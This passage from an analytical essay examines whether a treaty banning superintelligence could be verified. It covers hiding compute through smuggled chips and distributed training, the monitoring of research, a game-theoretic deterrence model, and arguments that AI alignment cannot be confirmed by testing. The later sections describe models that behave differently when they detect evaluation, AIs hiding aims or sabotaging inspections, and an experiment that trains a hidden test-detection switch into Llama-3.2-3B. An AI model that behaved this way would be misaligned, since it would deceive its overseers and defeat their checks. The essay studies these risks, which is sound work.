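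A project could exceed the limit without building something dangerous, however. One estimate puts the training compute of a 2025 frontier model at 5×10^26 FLOP. A hidden site with 10,000 chips would need about four years to match that.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Power | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 5×10^26 FLOP | When Scher and colleagues expect a cooperating state to have registered such clusters |
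|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 5 months | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 4 years | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 40 years | Day 10 |
| 100 | 100 kW | 10 months | 400 years | Day 100 |
| 16 | 16 kW | 5 years | 2,500 years | Year 2 |

In the table, the sites that could match a frontier model in a reasonable time are also the hardest to hide, which makes the ban look fairly robust. But some frontier models took less compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with 6.6×10^25 FLOP, which 10,000 chips could perform in a little over six months.

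The table also doesn't account for continuing improvements in training methods, which let developers build equally capable models with less compute. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate that the compute required falls threefold each year, while Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. A cheat would still need 29 days to perform 10^24 operations, but the resulting model would be more capable.

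If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, a model as capable as the 5×10^26 one would take a twenty-seventh of the compute after three years. With 10,000 chips, training it would take about 54 days instead of four years. A cheat who kept to the four-year schedule would need only 370 chips, which would fit in four containers. If the compute needed fell sixtyfold each year, one year of progress would cut the four years to 24 days.

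The treaty's administrators could lower the limits to keep up with algorithmic progress. After those three years, they would have to cut the 10^24 limit to about 4×10^22 to ban the same abilities, and a 1,000-chip site would exceed the new limit in about a day. They would also have to register ever smaller clusters, until inspectors were looking for ordinary consumer hardware. Barnett rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, whereas governments could recover from some other problems, such as a trick for fooling the monitors on declared chips.

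Sixteen chips, the most that anyone could keep without registering, would perform roughly 4×10^23 FLOP in two years, about 1,200 times too little for the 2025 model. Threefold progress a year would close the gap in about six and a half years, and sixtyfold progress a year would close it in less than two. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, assumes, after corresponding with the treaty's drafters, that restrictions on research would hold progress to 50% a year. At that rate, closing the gap would take more than 17 years. Nobody knows whether the trend would continue for such small clusters, but a ban that limited training runs but not research would probably last years rather than decades.

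### Smuggled chips

A covert project could get its chips from smugglers. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have already been smuggled into China despite American export controls. Even 100,000 would be enough for the top row of the table if someone gathered them all in one place, but that would make them easier to find.

Barnett worries that smuggled chips have no formal records, so investigators could not use sales data to trace them as they otherwise would. Governments could run sting operations, watch repair shops, pay owners to hand chips in, or offer software updates that report a chip's location. These measures would work mainly against companies and criminals. A government running its own secret project could decline the update and would not need to fear a sting by its own police.

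AI chips typically stay in use for only a few years, so if inspectors tracked all new production, a hidden stock would gradually wear out without being replaced. But owners often retire chips because better ones are available, and a cheater who couldn't buy better ones would keep the old ones running. Better training methods would also make each surviving chip more useful.

### Many small sites instead of one large one

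Someone who can't hide a large data centre might instead spread the training across small sites, which is called distributed training. In ordinary training, thousands of chips constantly exchange results over very fast connections. Newer methods need far less communication because each site trains its own copy of the model for a while before the sites average what the copies have learned.

Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), built a simulator to find out how far a cheat could get with it. Every site had to stay under the treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents, the sites had ordinary home internet connections, and a run could last about two years. The simulator starts with the operations that the chips perform and marks them down for the inefficiency of working apart:

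C_local = C_throughput × η

C_quality = C_local × χ

C_throughput is the number of operations performed, and η is the share that remains useful after losses from distributing the training. Infrequent communication wastes 2–10% of the compute, and compressing the messages wastes about 1%. The biggest loss usually comes from averaging copies that have learned different things, which leaves 15–90% of the compute useful. Splitting one copy of the model across several sites causes further losses. χ is the penalty for training a smaller model on more data than is efficient, which the cheat has to do because a small site lacks the memory for a large model.

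Rahman found that two sites with $1.6 million of hardware could pass 10^24 FLOP of C_local. Passing 10^25 took 34 sites and $31 million, which is a trivial sum for a government, and passing 10^26 took about 4,700 sites and $3.8 billion.

The $3.8 billion run at the top end is less alarming than it looks, because after the χ penalty it is equivalent to only about 2×10^25 FLOP of ordinary training, around a third of the estimate for GPT-5. Rahman thinks this penalty is too harsh for mild cases, but this is not one of them. The claim that distributed training can produce models "as capable as current frontier models" therefore seems too strong.

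The evidence is also much better for small runs. Rahman fitted the main penalties to experiments with no more than 16 copies of models with up to 16 billion parameters, then extrapolated to models up to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. The largest published run of this kind, Covenant-72B, used 4.8×10^23 FLOP, about half the treaty's limit, and in some respects went better than the simulator had predicted. The claim that cheats could cross 10^24 FLOP therefore goes only slightly beyond existing practice, while the results for 10^26 go far beyond it.

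A successful ban would also make long illegal training runs more attractive. Today it makes little sense to train a model for more than about four and a half months, because a rival who starts later with better chips, better methods and more money will produce a better model. Rahman calculates that a run of about two years would become worthwhile if the treaty slowed improvements in chips and methods and growth in spending. But a longer run would also give whistleblowers and inspectors more time to expose it.

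MIRI has already changed its proposal in response. Its *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) would also require owners to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of AI-chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s. This would nearly double the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and force the cheat to use five times as many sites. MIRI argues that technicians would have to visit tens of thousands of sites, and that nobody could guarantee every technician would keep quiet.

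That is persuasive for the largest runs, but much less persuasive for a run of 10^25 FLOP. Five times 34 is 170 sites, and a small, loyal team could probably maintain that many. Inspectors who found one site might also struggle to prove that it belonged to a network. Rahman expects monitoring internet traffic or limiting connection speeds to help little, and recommends a registry of chips because a distributed project needs more chips than an efficient data centre.

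Some critics doubt that compliance would stay observable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the argument of one sceptic, Mueller, who thinks that AI compute is just distributed computing and that governing it would require unrealistic control over computers in general. The paper concludes that if distributed training keeps scaling up, large training runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade. That forecast concerns methods nobody has yet tried at frontier scale, and the treaty's research ban is supposed to prevent such advances in distributed training.

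### Research leaves fewer traces

The draft treaty would ban research into much better training methods, distributed training, kinds of AI other than machine learning, and more efficient AI chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible mechanisms for checking compliance with such bans.

Monitoring hardware reveals much less about research than about training. Scher cites an earlier study of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with less than 8 H100-equivalents. That is half of what the treaty lets people own without registering, and Scher considers clusters of that size effectively undetectable. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and testing them at larger scale requires more chips, which increases the risk of discovery.

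People are easier to track. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, perhaps a few hundred of them critical to frontier work. Scher estimates that, overall, the researchers who matter number in the thousands or tens of thousands. Inspectors could interview them, follow their careers and ask what the missing ones were doing. Barnett thinks a government would find it hard to recruit top researchers into a secret programme without anyone noticing.

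Inspectors could also work inside the organisations most likely to break the rules. Scher suggests resident auditors, records that inspectors can demand, and regular statements from at least five employees in different divisions confirming that no forbidden research is going on. These statements would be easy to collect but would do little against a competent adversary. Whistleblowers are more promising, and Scher would consider paying them. America's financial regulator gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. However, a government running a secret programme could threaten potential whistleblowers.

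Under one proposal, reviewers could read the code for every monitored training run and look for methods that nobody had published before the ban. An unfamiliar method would suggest illegal research. This would make secret research less useful even if inspectors never found it. A hidden team that discovered a better training method on a few chips would probably want to use it on a large cluster to get the full benefit, and most large clusters would be under inspection. The check fails if the team also has a large hidden cluster.

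Scher wants AI systems to do much of this code review, so that human inspectors would see fewer commercial secrets. This gives the ban a small alignment problem, because the reviewing AIs would have to be competent, hard to fool and not inclined to sabotage the inspections. People may be able to verify this for weak models doing a narrow job, but relying on them is still a problem for anyone who prefers a ban because it avoids having to trust AIs.

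Criminal penalties would discourage most people, whether or not inspectors could catch them. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. Even if the estimate is right, it could mislead, because the remaining effort might come mostly from a few well-funded state programmes.

The biggest threat to this part of the ban is that AI systems may soon do most AI research. Inspectors could then no longer rely on the small number of human experts, who attend conferences and may defect. A model's weights are also easy to copy. Barnett notes that the weights of the top openly released models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and that a model trained on 10,000 or more chips can run on a few. The owner of a model that can do AI research could delete every copy and still be unable to prove it to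 anyone else.

Scher concludes that the hardest problem is secret data centres, where people or AIs could run experiments and work on ideas. Today a covert project needs both experts and chips, so inspectors can try to find it by looking for either. If AIs learn to do the research before governments agree on a ban, a covert project will need only chips.

### Which violations inspectors would see

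Compliance would be easiest for outsiders to observe for new chips, declared data centres and very large undeclared ones. Any major government could probably satisfy itself on all three if the inspected country granted access and accepted the cost. Compliance would be much harder to observe if a state hid tens of thousands of chips or spread them over many small sites. Inspectors would then depend on informants and intelligence, and there is no good public estimate of how likely they would be to find a violation. Small experiments, work inside closed military facilities and the use of stolen copies of existing models could continue for years without leaving a physical sign.

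How much this hidden part matters depends on how much compute it would take to build a superintelligence, which nobody knows. If it took 10^28 FLOP, even 100,000 hidden chips would need about eight years, and inspectors could miss many small violations without much risk. If a few hundred chips and a clever new method were enough, a state could follow every rule that inspectors can check and still build one.

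## Whether a violation would be detected in time to stop it

Finding a covert project prevents superintelligence only if someone then stops it in time. The response window is the time available to do both, from the start of the violation until stopping it would no longer help. If inspectors take eight months to find a secret training run and governments take another five to shut it down, a 12-month window is too short.

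Some arms treaties worked without a tight deadline for detecting violations. Under the INF Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. According to the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, nobody could guarantee that the Soviets would not hide a missile. The agency was satisfied anyway, because it expected to notice if the Soviets tested hidden missiles, trained troops to use them or maintained their bases. Without testing, training and maintenance, the missiles would not be militarily significant, so the treaty met Nitze's standard. A covert AI project has no comparable exposed stage, because its staff can test a model in the building where they trained it. Monitoring therefore has to catch them while they are still developing the model.

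### How nuclear inspectors decide what is timely

Nuclear inspectors work to deadlines. They estimate how long a state would need to make finished metal weapon parts from the amount of material that might be enough for one bomb, such as 8 kg of plutonium. In its glossary, the IAEA calls this period the conversion time. The agency assumes that the state has already built its workshops, practised the work and finished every non-nuclear part of the bomb.

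The agency then sets goals for how soon its inspectors should detect a diversion. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, compares the goals of the time with the conversion times:

| Diverted material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Unirradiated compounds of these, such as oxides | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
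| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Cochran finds the shortest conversion time realistic. He works out from shipping dates in July 1945 that Los Alamos must have made the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He objects that the one-month goal is longer than a state needs to make the parts and too short for diplomacy to stop the state. A month would not even be enough for the agency's staff to report to its board and the board to report to the UN Security Council. Inspectors also visited less often than the goals required, because money was short and member countries resisted.

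A ban on superintelligence would need its own estimate of conversion time, the time a cheat would take to get from hidden chips to a superintelligence. Nuclear experts could base their estimates on real bomb programmes, but nobody has built a superintelligence. MIRI guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring. Matching the training compute of a 2025 frontier model would take the four years already calculated with 10,000 of them, but only about a month with 500,000. Inspectors who didn't know how many were hidden would have to plan on having only a month.

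### A secret advance

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to calculate the window and what it would cost to monitor a pause properly. Gan wanted to test deals like the AI Futures Project's Plan A, under which the United States and China would pause for five years.

In his model, a leading country and a follower six months behind it both stop improving their AI but continue safety research. The follower then secretly resumes. Its progress comes from its own research and from copying the leader:

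follower's speed = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

Here δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month, about 10.6%. Copying accounts for 81% of the follower's progress at first, but there is less left to copy as the gap closes. The follower therefore needs 12 months, rather than six, to catch a leader that makes no further progress. The six- and 12-month figures are assumptions that Gan took from the AI Futures Project and used to fit the copying rate.

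The countries keep installing chips during the pause. Compute doubles every six months, but research capacity doubles only every year because extra compute brings diminishing returns. A follower that starts cheating later has more chips with which to close the same gap, so it catches up faster. It needs 12 months if it starts on the first day, 8.6 months if it starts after a year, and 5.74 months if it starts after two. A monitoring system that takes ten months to find a secret project is fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later, even though neither country has openly changed its behavior.

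### What would deter a cheat, and what the parties would pay

Gan assumes that evidence of cheating turns up at random, at an average rate of m findings a month. The chance that at least one turns up within a window of w months is:

1 − e^(−mw)

He then gives each country a score for every outcome. Each gets 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 in an open race. A country that advances secretly gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't respond, and a country that waits while its rival advances gets 0.6. The scores combine the value of survival and strategic control, the costs of development and the risk of catastrophe. That risk is 10% if neither country advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do.

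If the victim finds out in time, it restarts its own programme and both countries end up in the race. Otherwise the cheat gets its 3.2. Complying is at least as good as cheating if:

2.5 ≥ (1 − e^(−mw)) × 1.0 + e^(−mw) × 3.2

The deterrence condition simplifies to mw ≥ 0.383. With a 12-month window, 0.032 findings a month are enough to meet it, or about one every 31 months on average.

Both countries must also prefer the deal to racing, which is called the participation condition. Compliance is worth 1.5 more to each country than racing, but at m findings a month, monitoring reduces that advantage by 27 × m. Neither country will therefore accept more than 1.5 / 27 = 0.056 findings a month.

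Both conditions can hold only while the window is at least 0.383 / 0.056, or 6.89 months. The follower's window shrinks to that length at month 18.9. After that, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the deal is worth, and at least one country would rather race. Doubling the cost of monitoring rules out a deal from the first day. Halving it keeps cooperation possible until month 31.8, when Gan's 36-month pause is so close to its end that the leader would restart on schedule before a cheater could catch up.

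Closer rivals have less time. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, so cooperation is never supportable at the baseline cost. At half that cost, the countries could start a deal, but Gan's formula implies it would last only about five months. This is discouraging for a US-China treaty if the two countries turn out to be closely matched.

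### Enough to deter a cheat, too little to stop one

At the minimum level that deters, a secret advance has a 32% chance of being discovered in time, so an attempt would succeed 68% of the time. Some analysts once thought a similar chance of discovery, 30%, would deter a secret nuclear test.

This can be a sensible bargain for the two governments, because if deterrence works, neither tries to cheat and they save money on inspectors. But at the minimum, cheating and complying are worth the same, so a small difference in outlook is enough to make a government cheat. If a leader valued an unanswered advance at 3.5 instead of 3.2, cheating would be worth 0.68 × 3.5 + 0.32 × 1.0 = 2.7, more than the 2.5 for complying.

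Assurance is a stricter standard than deterrence, because it requires that even a government that does try will probably fail. To hold the chance of success to 10% over a 12-month window, the countries would need ln(10) / 12 = 0.19 findings a month. That is six times the minimum for deterrence and more than three times the 0.056 that they would pay for. The gap widens as the window shrinks:

| Months into the pause | Follower's window (months) | Findings a month needed to deter | Findings a month needed to hold success to 10% | Chance of success at 0.056 findings a month |
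|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 0.19 | 51% |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 0.27 | 62% |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 0.32 | 67% |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.40 | 73% |

Even on the first day, the most monitoring that the two countries would accept gives a cheat roughly even odds.

Harsher penalties would improve deterrence but not assurance. If a cheat who was caught ended up with 0 instead of 1.0, a 22% chance of discovery would be enough to deter cheating. Governments that cared only about deterrence could then cut back on inspections, and an attempt would succeed 78% of the time.

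Nuclear inspectors have had a similar debate. *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards* (Jennekens and Lovett, 1989) reported that many member states were putting more emphasis on assurance that nobody had diverted material than on deterring diversion through the risk of early detection. The IAEA's glossary describes deterrence as "essentially non-quantifiable", which is a good reason for a ban not to rely on it alone.

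### How far to trust the numbers

Gan chose the scores himself and says that no evidence guides the values he put on survival and control, so the 18.9 months are an illustration rather than a forecast. The gap between deterrence and assurance depends less on the exact scores. In his formula, a detection chance below 90% is enough for deterrence unless the gain from undetected cheating over racing is more than ten times the gain from cooperating over racing. In the example it is only about one and a half times. But whether governments would accept the monitoring needed for assurance depends on its cost, which is also invented. If that cost fell by about 71%, they would accept enough monitoring on the first day to limit a cheat's chance of success to 10%.

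The model has only two countries, and every finding in it is true and public. If false alarms were possible, a government might restart its programme in response to one. Gan also uses the same detection rate for large and small projects, although large ones are much easier to find. The chance of detection depends on m multiplied by w, so a project that finishes ten times faster but is ten times easier to spot is no more likely to escape detection. If large projects stand out enough, inspectors may do better against them than the short windows suggest.

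The most important assumption for a ban is what counts as a decisive advance. In the game, a cheat succeeds by overtaking the leader's paused AI, which is still well short of superintelligence. Suppose the weak follower starts cheating on the first day and the leader does nothing for 36 months. The follower overtakes the leader, but the leader then restarts and is still the first to build an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6. The follower would take longer, and even 0.056 findings a month would give an 89% chance of catching it within those 39.6 months.

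A stronger cheat would leave inspectors much less time. If the leader cheated at full speed, it could reach that level in 18 months if it started when the pause began, or in 6.5 months if it waited two years before starting. At 0.056 findings a month, inspectors would miss the 18-month attempt 37% of the time and the 6.5-month attempt 70% of the time. The risk of detecting a violation too late therefore remains worrying for a powerful cheat that can hide a large programme, but mostly disappears for a weak one.

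### Making the window longer

Capping compute is the most direct way to stop the window from shrinking, because in the model it shrinks only as research capacity grows. Gan doesn't test a cap, but he finds that cooperation would become unsupportable at month 10.9 if compute doubled every three months instead of every six. If a cheat's stock of chips stopped growing, its catch-up time would stop falling. Tracking every new chip, as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires, would help prevent that growth. Better training methods would still shorten the window.

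Governments could also respond faster. The 18.9 months assume that the victim restarts as soon as it learns of the cheating. A delay of one month brings the date forward to 14.8 months, and a delay of two months brings it to 10.9. Cochran's complaint about slow diplomacy therefore has some force here. The parties would need to agree in advance on how to respond to a finding of cheating, since a few months of argument could use up most of the available time.

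Gan suggests that the countries commit to the same safety research and let inspectors verify it. He estimates that this would cut the risk of catastrophe under cooperation by about a third, which would make the deal worth more to both sides and keep cooperation supportable until month 25.5. But this would make governments less inclined to cheat without making cheating easier to detect. A 27% chance of detection would then be enough to deter them, and at that rate an attempt would succeed 73% of the time.

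### After a finding

The political scientist Fred Iklé, who later ran the American arms control agency, thought negotiators worried too much about detection. *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960) argues that the risk of detection deters a state from cheating only if the state expects the consequences to outweigh the gains. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) explains Iklé's distinction between two kinds of military response. A restorative response returns both sides to where they would have been without the treaty. Iklé thought this a weak deterrent, because the violator may end up no worse off than if it had never signed. A punitive response goes further, for instance with an arms build-up that leaves the violator worse off than before.

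In Gan's model, a victim that detects cheating in time restarts its own programme. This protects the victim's position, and the cheat suffers only because a race is bad for everyone. For a ban, this response is close to self-defeating, because it ends the ban and, on Gan's numbers, raises the risk of catastrophe from 20% with one country advancing to 40% with both.

The threat to restart is also least believable when AI is most dangerous. Gan replaces his own risk figures with those of the scenario he is testing, in which a race from the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would then rather let its rival get ahead than join the race, so no amount of monitoring deters a violation. After about six months of safety research, the risk of a race falls enough for the threat to work, but cooperation can be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

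Anyone who expects superintelligence to kill everybody therefore needs a response that stops the violator. MIRI proposes starting with diplomacy and sanctions and going as far as destroying the country's AI infrastructure, even if that country would see this as grounds for military retaliation. It argues that leaders who believed the danger was existential would be willing to do this. They might be willing to do it to a small state, but the threat is much less credible against a nuclear power. The government most likely to cheat is also one that doesn't share MIRI's view of the danger and expects others to hesitate.

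Governments would also argue about the evidence. Roberts recalls that the Reagan administration failed to convince many allies that the Soviet Union and its proxies were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. The Clinton administration had similar trouble over a pharmaceutical plant it bombed in Sudan. He suggests that some governments find it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to act on it. Photographs might prove that a secret data centre exists, but its owner could still claim that the chips were only running old models.

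Even governments that accepted the evidence might not know how much time they had left to stop the violation. One idea is for international authorities to run a closely supervised "shadow" project, using only as many chips as they think a cheat could have hidden, to see how far it gets. This would help them judge how quickly to act, but it would also mean working towards what they had banned. MIRI is undecided about the idea and worries that it could amount to a plan to "chase a ghost off of a cliff."

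## Why the alignment of a superintelligence may be unknowable in advance

A government that finds a covert superintelligence project may still have months to stop it. A misaligned superintelligence could leave almost no time to respond, because the first clear sign of misalignment may be that it has already taken control. Developers would therefore need to know that it was aligned before it was able to take control. Several arguments, some about AI and some about computers in general, are supposed to show that they can't know this in advance.

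### Before and after

Yudkowsky and Soares argue from the order of events. In If Anyone Builds It's *A Closer Look at Before and After*, they divide AI development into two periods. Before, an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction. After, it could do so if it preferred to. The argument runs like this:

1. Past some level of capability, nobody can correct a misaligned AI.
2. Developers therefore have to finish their testing before the AI reaches that level.
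3. Conditions afterwards will differ from every test, because only then will the AI have a real option of taking over.
4. A capable AI with bad aims has a reason to pass the tests.

For example, someone might consider making a co-worker called Bob dictator of the country. Bob could first serve as mock dictator of a town, to see whether he abuses his power. But the townspeople could still beat him up and deny him the real job, so good behaviour there would be weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

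The Cold Takes essay *High-level hopes for AI alignment* distinguishes two easily confused problems. The "Lance Armstrong problem" is that good behaviour looks the same as well-hidden bad behaviour. It is named after the cyclist, who seemed unusually clean while running a sophisticated doping operation. The "King Lear problem" is that a system may really be well behaved while humans are in charge and stop once they aren't. Only the Armstrong problem involves deception. A perfect lie detector would solve it, but could still pass a system that had no plan to take over and would form one only when it got the opportunity. A superintelligence's alignment may therefore be unknowable in advance even if nobody ever builds a deceptive AI.

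### Warnings from weaker systems

Some alignment researchers object that there will be many systems like Bob. Companies will give the early ones an intern's work, later ones a manager's, and perhaps eventually a town and then a province to run. Each step would be a fairly realistic test for the next. For the catastrophe to come without warning, every system would have to hide its aims perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. If a misaligned model hid its aims on 99% of the occasions when it was tempted, and its slips were independent, it would have only a 0.7% chance of getting through 500 such occasions without a slip. A system that expected its developers to replace it might also try to take over early, despite poor odds.

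This is a good reason to expect some warnings. But the calculation assumes that the model is tempted to take over and has something to hide. A model that sees no realistic chance of success may never consider a takeover, in which case there are no slips to catch.

Developers also have to respond well to the warnings they get. If they train a model until it stops misbehaving, they may have removed the cause of the misbehaviour, or only the part they could see. After several rounds of this, any remaining misalignment will be the kind their methods miss. Gradual growth in capability makes a catastrophe without warning less likely, but at some point an AI still goes from being unable to take over to being able to, and nobody can test that step under real conditions in advance.

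### From tested to untested conditions

People rely on things in untested conditions all the time. A machine that works in America will usually work in Australia, even if its makers never tried it there. Pointing out that conditions will be different doesn't show that the difference matters.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply with the example of Newton's mechanics, which made excellent predictions for everything from cannonballs to planets but fails at speeds close to that of light. They imagine aliens who offer humanity great wealth for completing an interstellar delivery but will destroy humanity if the delivery fails. Scientists relying on Newton's mechanics would have had a great deal of evidence that they were ready. The main hints that they weren't would have been small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in the orbit of Mercury.

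The two cases differ in whether the new conditions change something the result depends on. Even the American machine may fail if plugged in, because Australian sockets supply nearly twice the voltage, and it takes some knowledge of electricity to see that voltage matters and the operator's accent doesn't. For an AI, a real chance to seize power matters a great deal if it has aims that power would serve, and hardly at all if it doesn't. Whether the tests generalise therefore depends on the AI's aims, which are what the tests were meant to find out.

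Developers could try to get around this by giving the model a fake opportunity to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares object that a model weak enough to fall for a fake differs from one that has built a real weapon or escape route and understands it in detail.

Alignment may still carry over, but test results alone can't establish whether it will. Developers would also need a theory of how AI minds work that was good enough to predict behaviour in untested conditions. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that engineers with a comparably good theory of their own field occasionally succeed at the first attempt, as the designers of some space probes did, but they think AI researchers are nowhere near having such a theory of AI.

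### Help from other AIs, and a look inside

The theory might come from AI. Cold Takes compares humanity to an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. The child can't judge the candidates, but could get them to criticise each other and then check only some basic facts.

Using AIs to review a candidate AI works well when a flaw is hard to find but easy to confirm, like a bug in a program. It works much less well when the reviewers report finding nothing, because people can't tell a thorough search from a lazy or dishonest one. Reviewers trained in the same way as the candidate may share its faults. Developers could use weaker AIs that they have more reason to trust, but those reviewers will miss more as the candidate gets stronger. Yudkowsky and Soares add that any scheme in which superintelligences police each other would face its first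 real test when failure was already fatal.

Inspecting a model's internals is more promising, because it doesn't rely on the model's behaviour. Cold Takes distinguishes basic mind-reading, which would reveal whether a model was being deceptive or had some strange goal, from a detailed understanding of how it thinks. Even the basic kind would give early warnings. An AI would presumably also find it harder to disguise its internal workings than to behave well.

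Developers could ruin this tool by penalising every model whose internals look dangerous, since they may end up selecting models whose internals only look safe. The tool would also depend on a theory that researchers had tested only on weaker systems, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI's mind to change a good deal as it develops into a superintelligence. That worry is fair, but how serious it is depends partly on the method's track record. A method that had correctly predicted the behaviour of ten successive generations of models would deserve more trust with the eleventh than one tested on a single generation.

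### Models that look alike under test

Evaluation awareness means that a model behaves, or could behave, differently because it detects signs of being tested. This doesn't require anything like human awareness, since a model might have learned to respond differently to the tidy formatting common in test questions.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, works out what this does to testing. Let θ and θ′ be two hypotheses about a model, such as "it avoids harm everywhere" and "it avoids harm when it sees signs of a test". They are indistinguishable under an evaluation if:

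P_θ(D) = P_θ′(D) for every set of results D that the evaluation could produce

Each result has the same probability under both hypotheses. Santos-Grueiro's theorem assumes that the evaluator observes behaviour in only a finite set of situations, that models can make their behaviour depend on signs of testing, and that there are two models that act alike in all the tested situations but differently elsewhere. It follows that no test of behaviour alone can tell those two models apart. Passing shows only that a model belongs to a class of models that behave alike under test, some of which may be misaligned.

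The proof is short because it assumes that two such models exist, which is already most of the conclusion. Finite testing would leave this gap even if models never noticed the tests. Evaluation awareness makes the gap harder to close, because adding more tests of a kind the model can recognise doesn't help. Both models are equally likely to pass, so a pass is no evidence about which of the two is being tested (a likelihood ratio of 1 in Bayes' rule). A pass can still rule out many other models, and the theorem doesn't estimate how likely a given model is to be one of the bad ones.

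Santos-Grueiro illustrates the problem with simulated agents that cross a 10-by-10 grid containing deadly lava. Guardrails always mark the safe route in the test layouts but appear only half the time in real use. One agent always avoids the lava. The other takes the safe route when it sees plenty of guardrails, but otherwise takes a risky shortcut to save steps. Over 100,000 test runs, the careful agent failed 9 times and the shortcut-taking agent failed 8 times, so an examiner would have had no reason to prefer either. In real use, the careful agent failed 24 times in 100,000 runs and the shortcut-taking agent failed 48,381 times.

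An examiner who knew about the guardrails could have removed them from some of the tests, and Santos-Grueiro also derives a formula for how much this sort of thing helps:

V ≤ √(2I)

Here V is the largest possible difference between testing and real use in the probability of any behaviour, and I is the information the model's observations give it about whether it is in testing or real use. If it can't tell at all, I is zero and it must behave the same way in both. A perfectly reliable sign carries about 0.69 units of information. To guarantee a difference of no more than one percentage point, which is still a lot if the behaviour is a takeover, developers would have to keep I below 0.00005, about one 14,000th of the information in a perfectly reliable sign.

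The formula also makes the before-and-after argument more exact. Developers can remove guardrails, formatting and other giveaways from their tests. But having real power is a sign to the system that the test is over, and developers can't give it real power in a test without taking the risk they wanted to avoid.

### A switch that someone built in

To show that such models can exist, Santos-Grueiro made one from Meta's small language model Llama-3.2-3B. He trained it on about 1,500 examples to output "refuse" when an opening instruction marked the prompt as an evaluation and "comply" when the instruction marked it as normal use. The labels were harmless stand-ins for good and bad behaviour. On new prompts, the model gave the correct label every time.

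The switch stopped working when he reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. The model gave the intended label in only 15.9% of 2,880 trials, and in two-thirds of them it gave no valid label. When the new wording signalled normal use, the model chose "comply" in one of 1,440 trials.

Santos-Grueiro takes this as further evidence that test results are fragile. It is also fairly good news for testers, because anyone who varied the wording would have noticed something strange. A more capable model might respond to the meaning rather than the words, but this experiment doesn't show that.

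He also uses the result against people who expect training to favour simple models without hidden conditions. That goes too far, because he trained the condition in on purpose. The experiment shows that a hidden condition is possible and easy to train in, but showing whether ordinary training produces one would take evidence from models that weren't deliberately given one.

Otherwise his claims are modest. He presents the theorem as conditional, not as a universal impossibility, and he doesn't say that testing is useless or that a well-behaved model is probably deceptive. He suggests recording a model's internal states along with its answers, since two models that act alike may compute their answers differently, but he doesn't claim that current interpretability tools are good enough to give guarantees.

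### What no program can decide

Some researchers make a stronger claim, that verifying alignment is mathematically impossible. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which a journal published in 2021, start from the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no program can take any other program and its input and always say correctly whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Computer scientists call such a problem undecidable. The proof about harm then goes as follows:

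1. Suppose that a checker could always tell whether a program will harm humans.
2. Take any program T and write a new one, which runs T and then, if T ever stops, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms humans exactly when T stops, so the checker could be used to solve the halting problem.
4. Nothing can solve the halting problem, so the checker can't exist.

Rice's theorem extends this result to every question about what programs do, as long as the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. Whether a program is aligned is one such question.

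The proof is sound, but *On Controllability of AI* (2020) notes that it holds only for arbitrary programs. Alfonseca and colleagues extend it to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine must be able to simulate any program on any input. Under that assumption, the problem applies even to a single machine, since no checker could predict what it would do with every program that someone might give it. But a machine that can run any program doesn't have to do so, just as the owner of a laptop with enough memory to run any program can set it to stop every job after an hour.

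Alfonseca and colleagues reply that such restrictions would make a superintelligence useless for problems like epidemics, poverty and climate change. They may be right, but the theorem doesn't cover usefulness.

### What would take too long to check

Real computers have limited memory, so a checker could in principle work through everything a given system might do. But this could take longer than the age of the universe, and computer scientists call such problems intractable.

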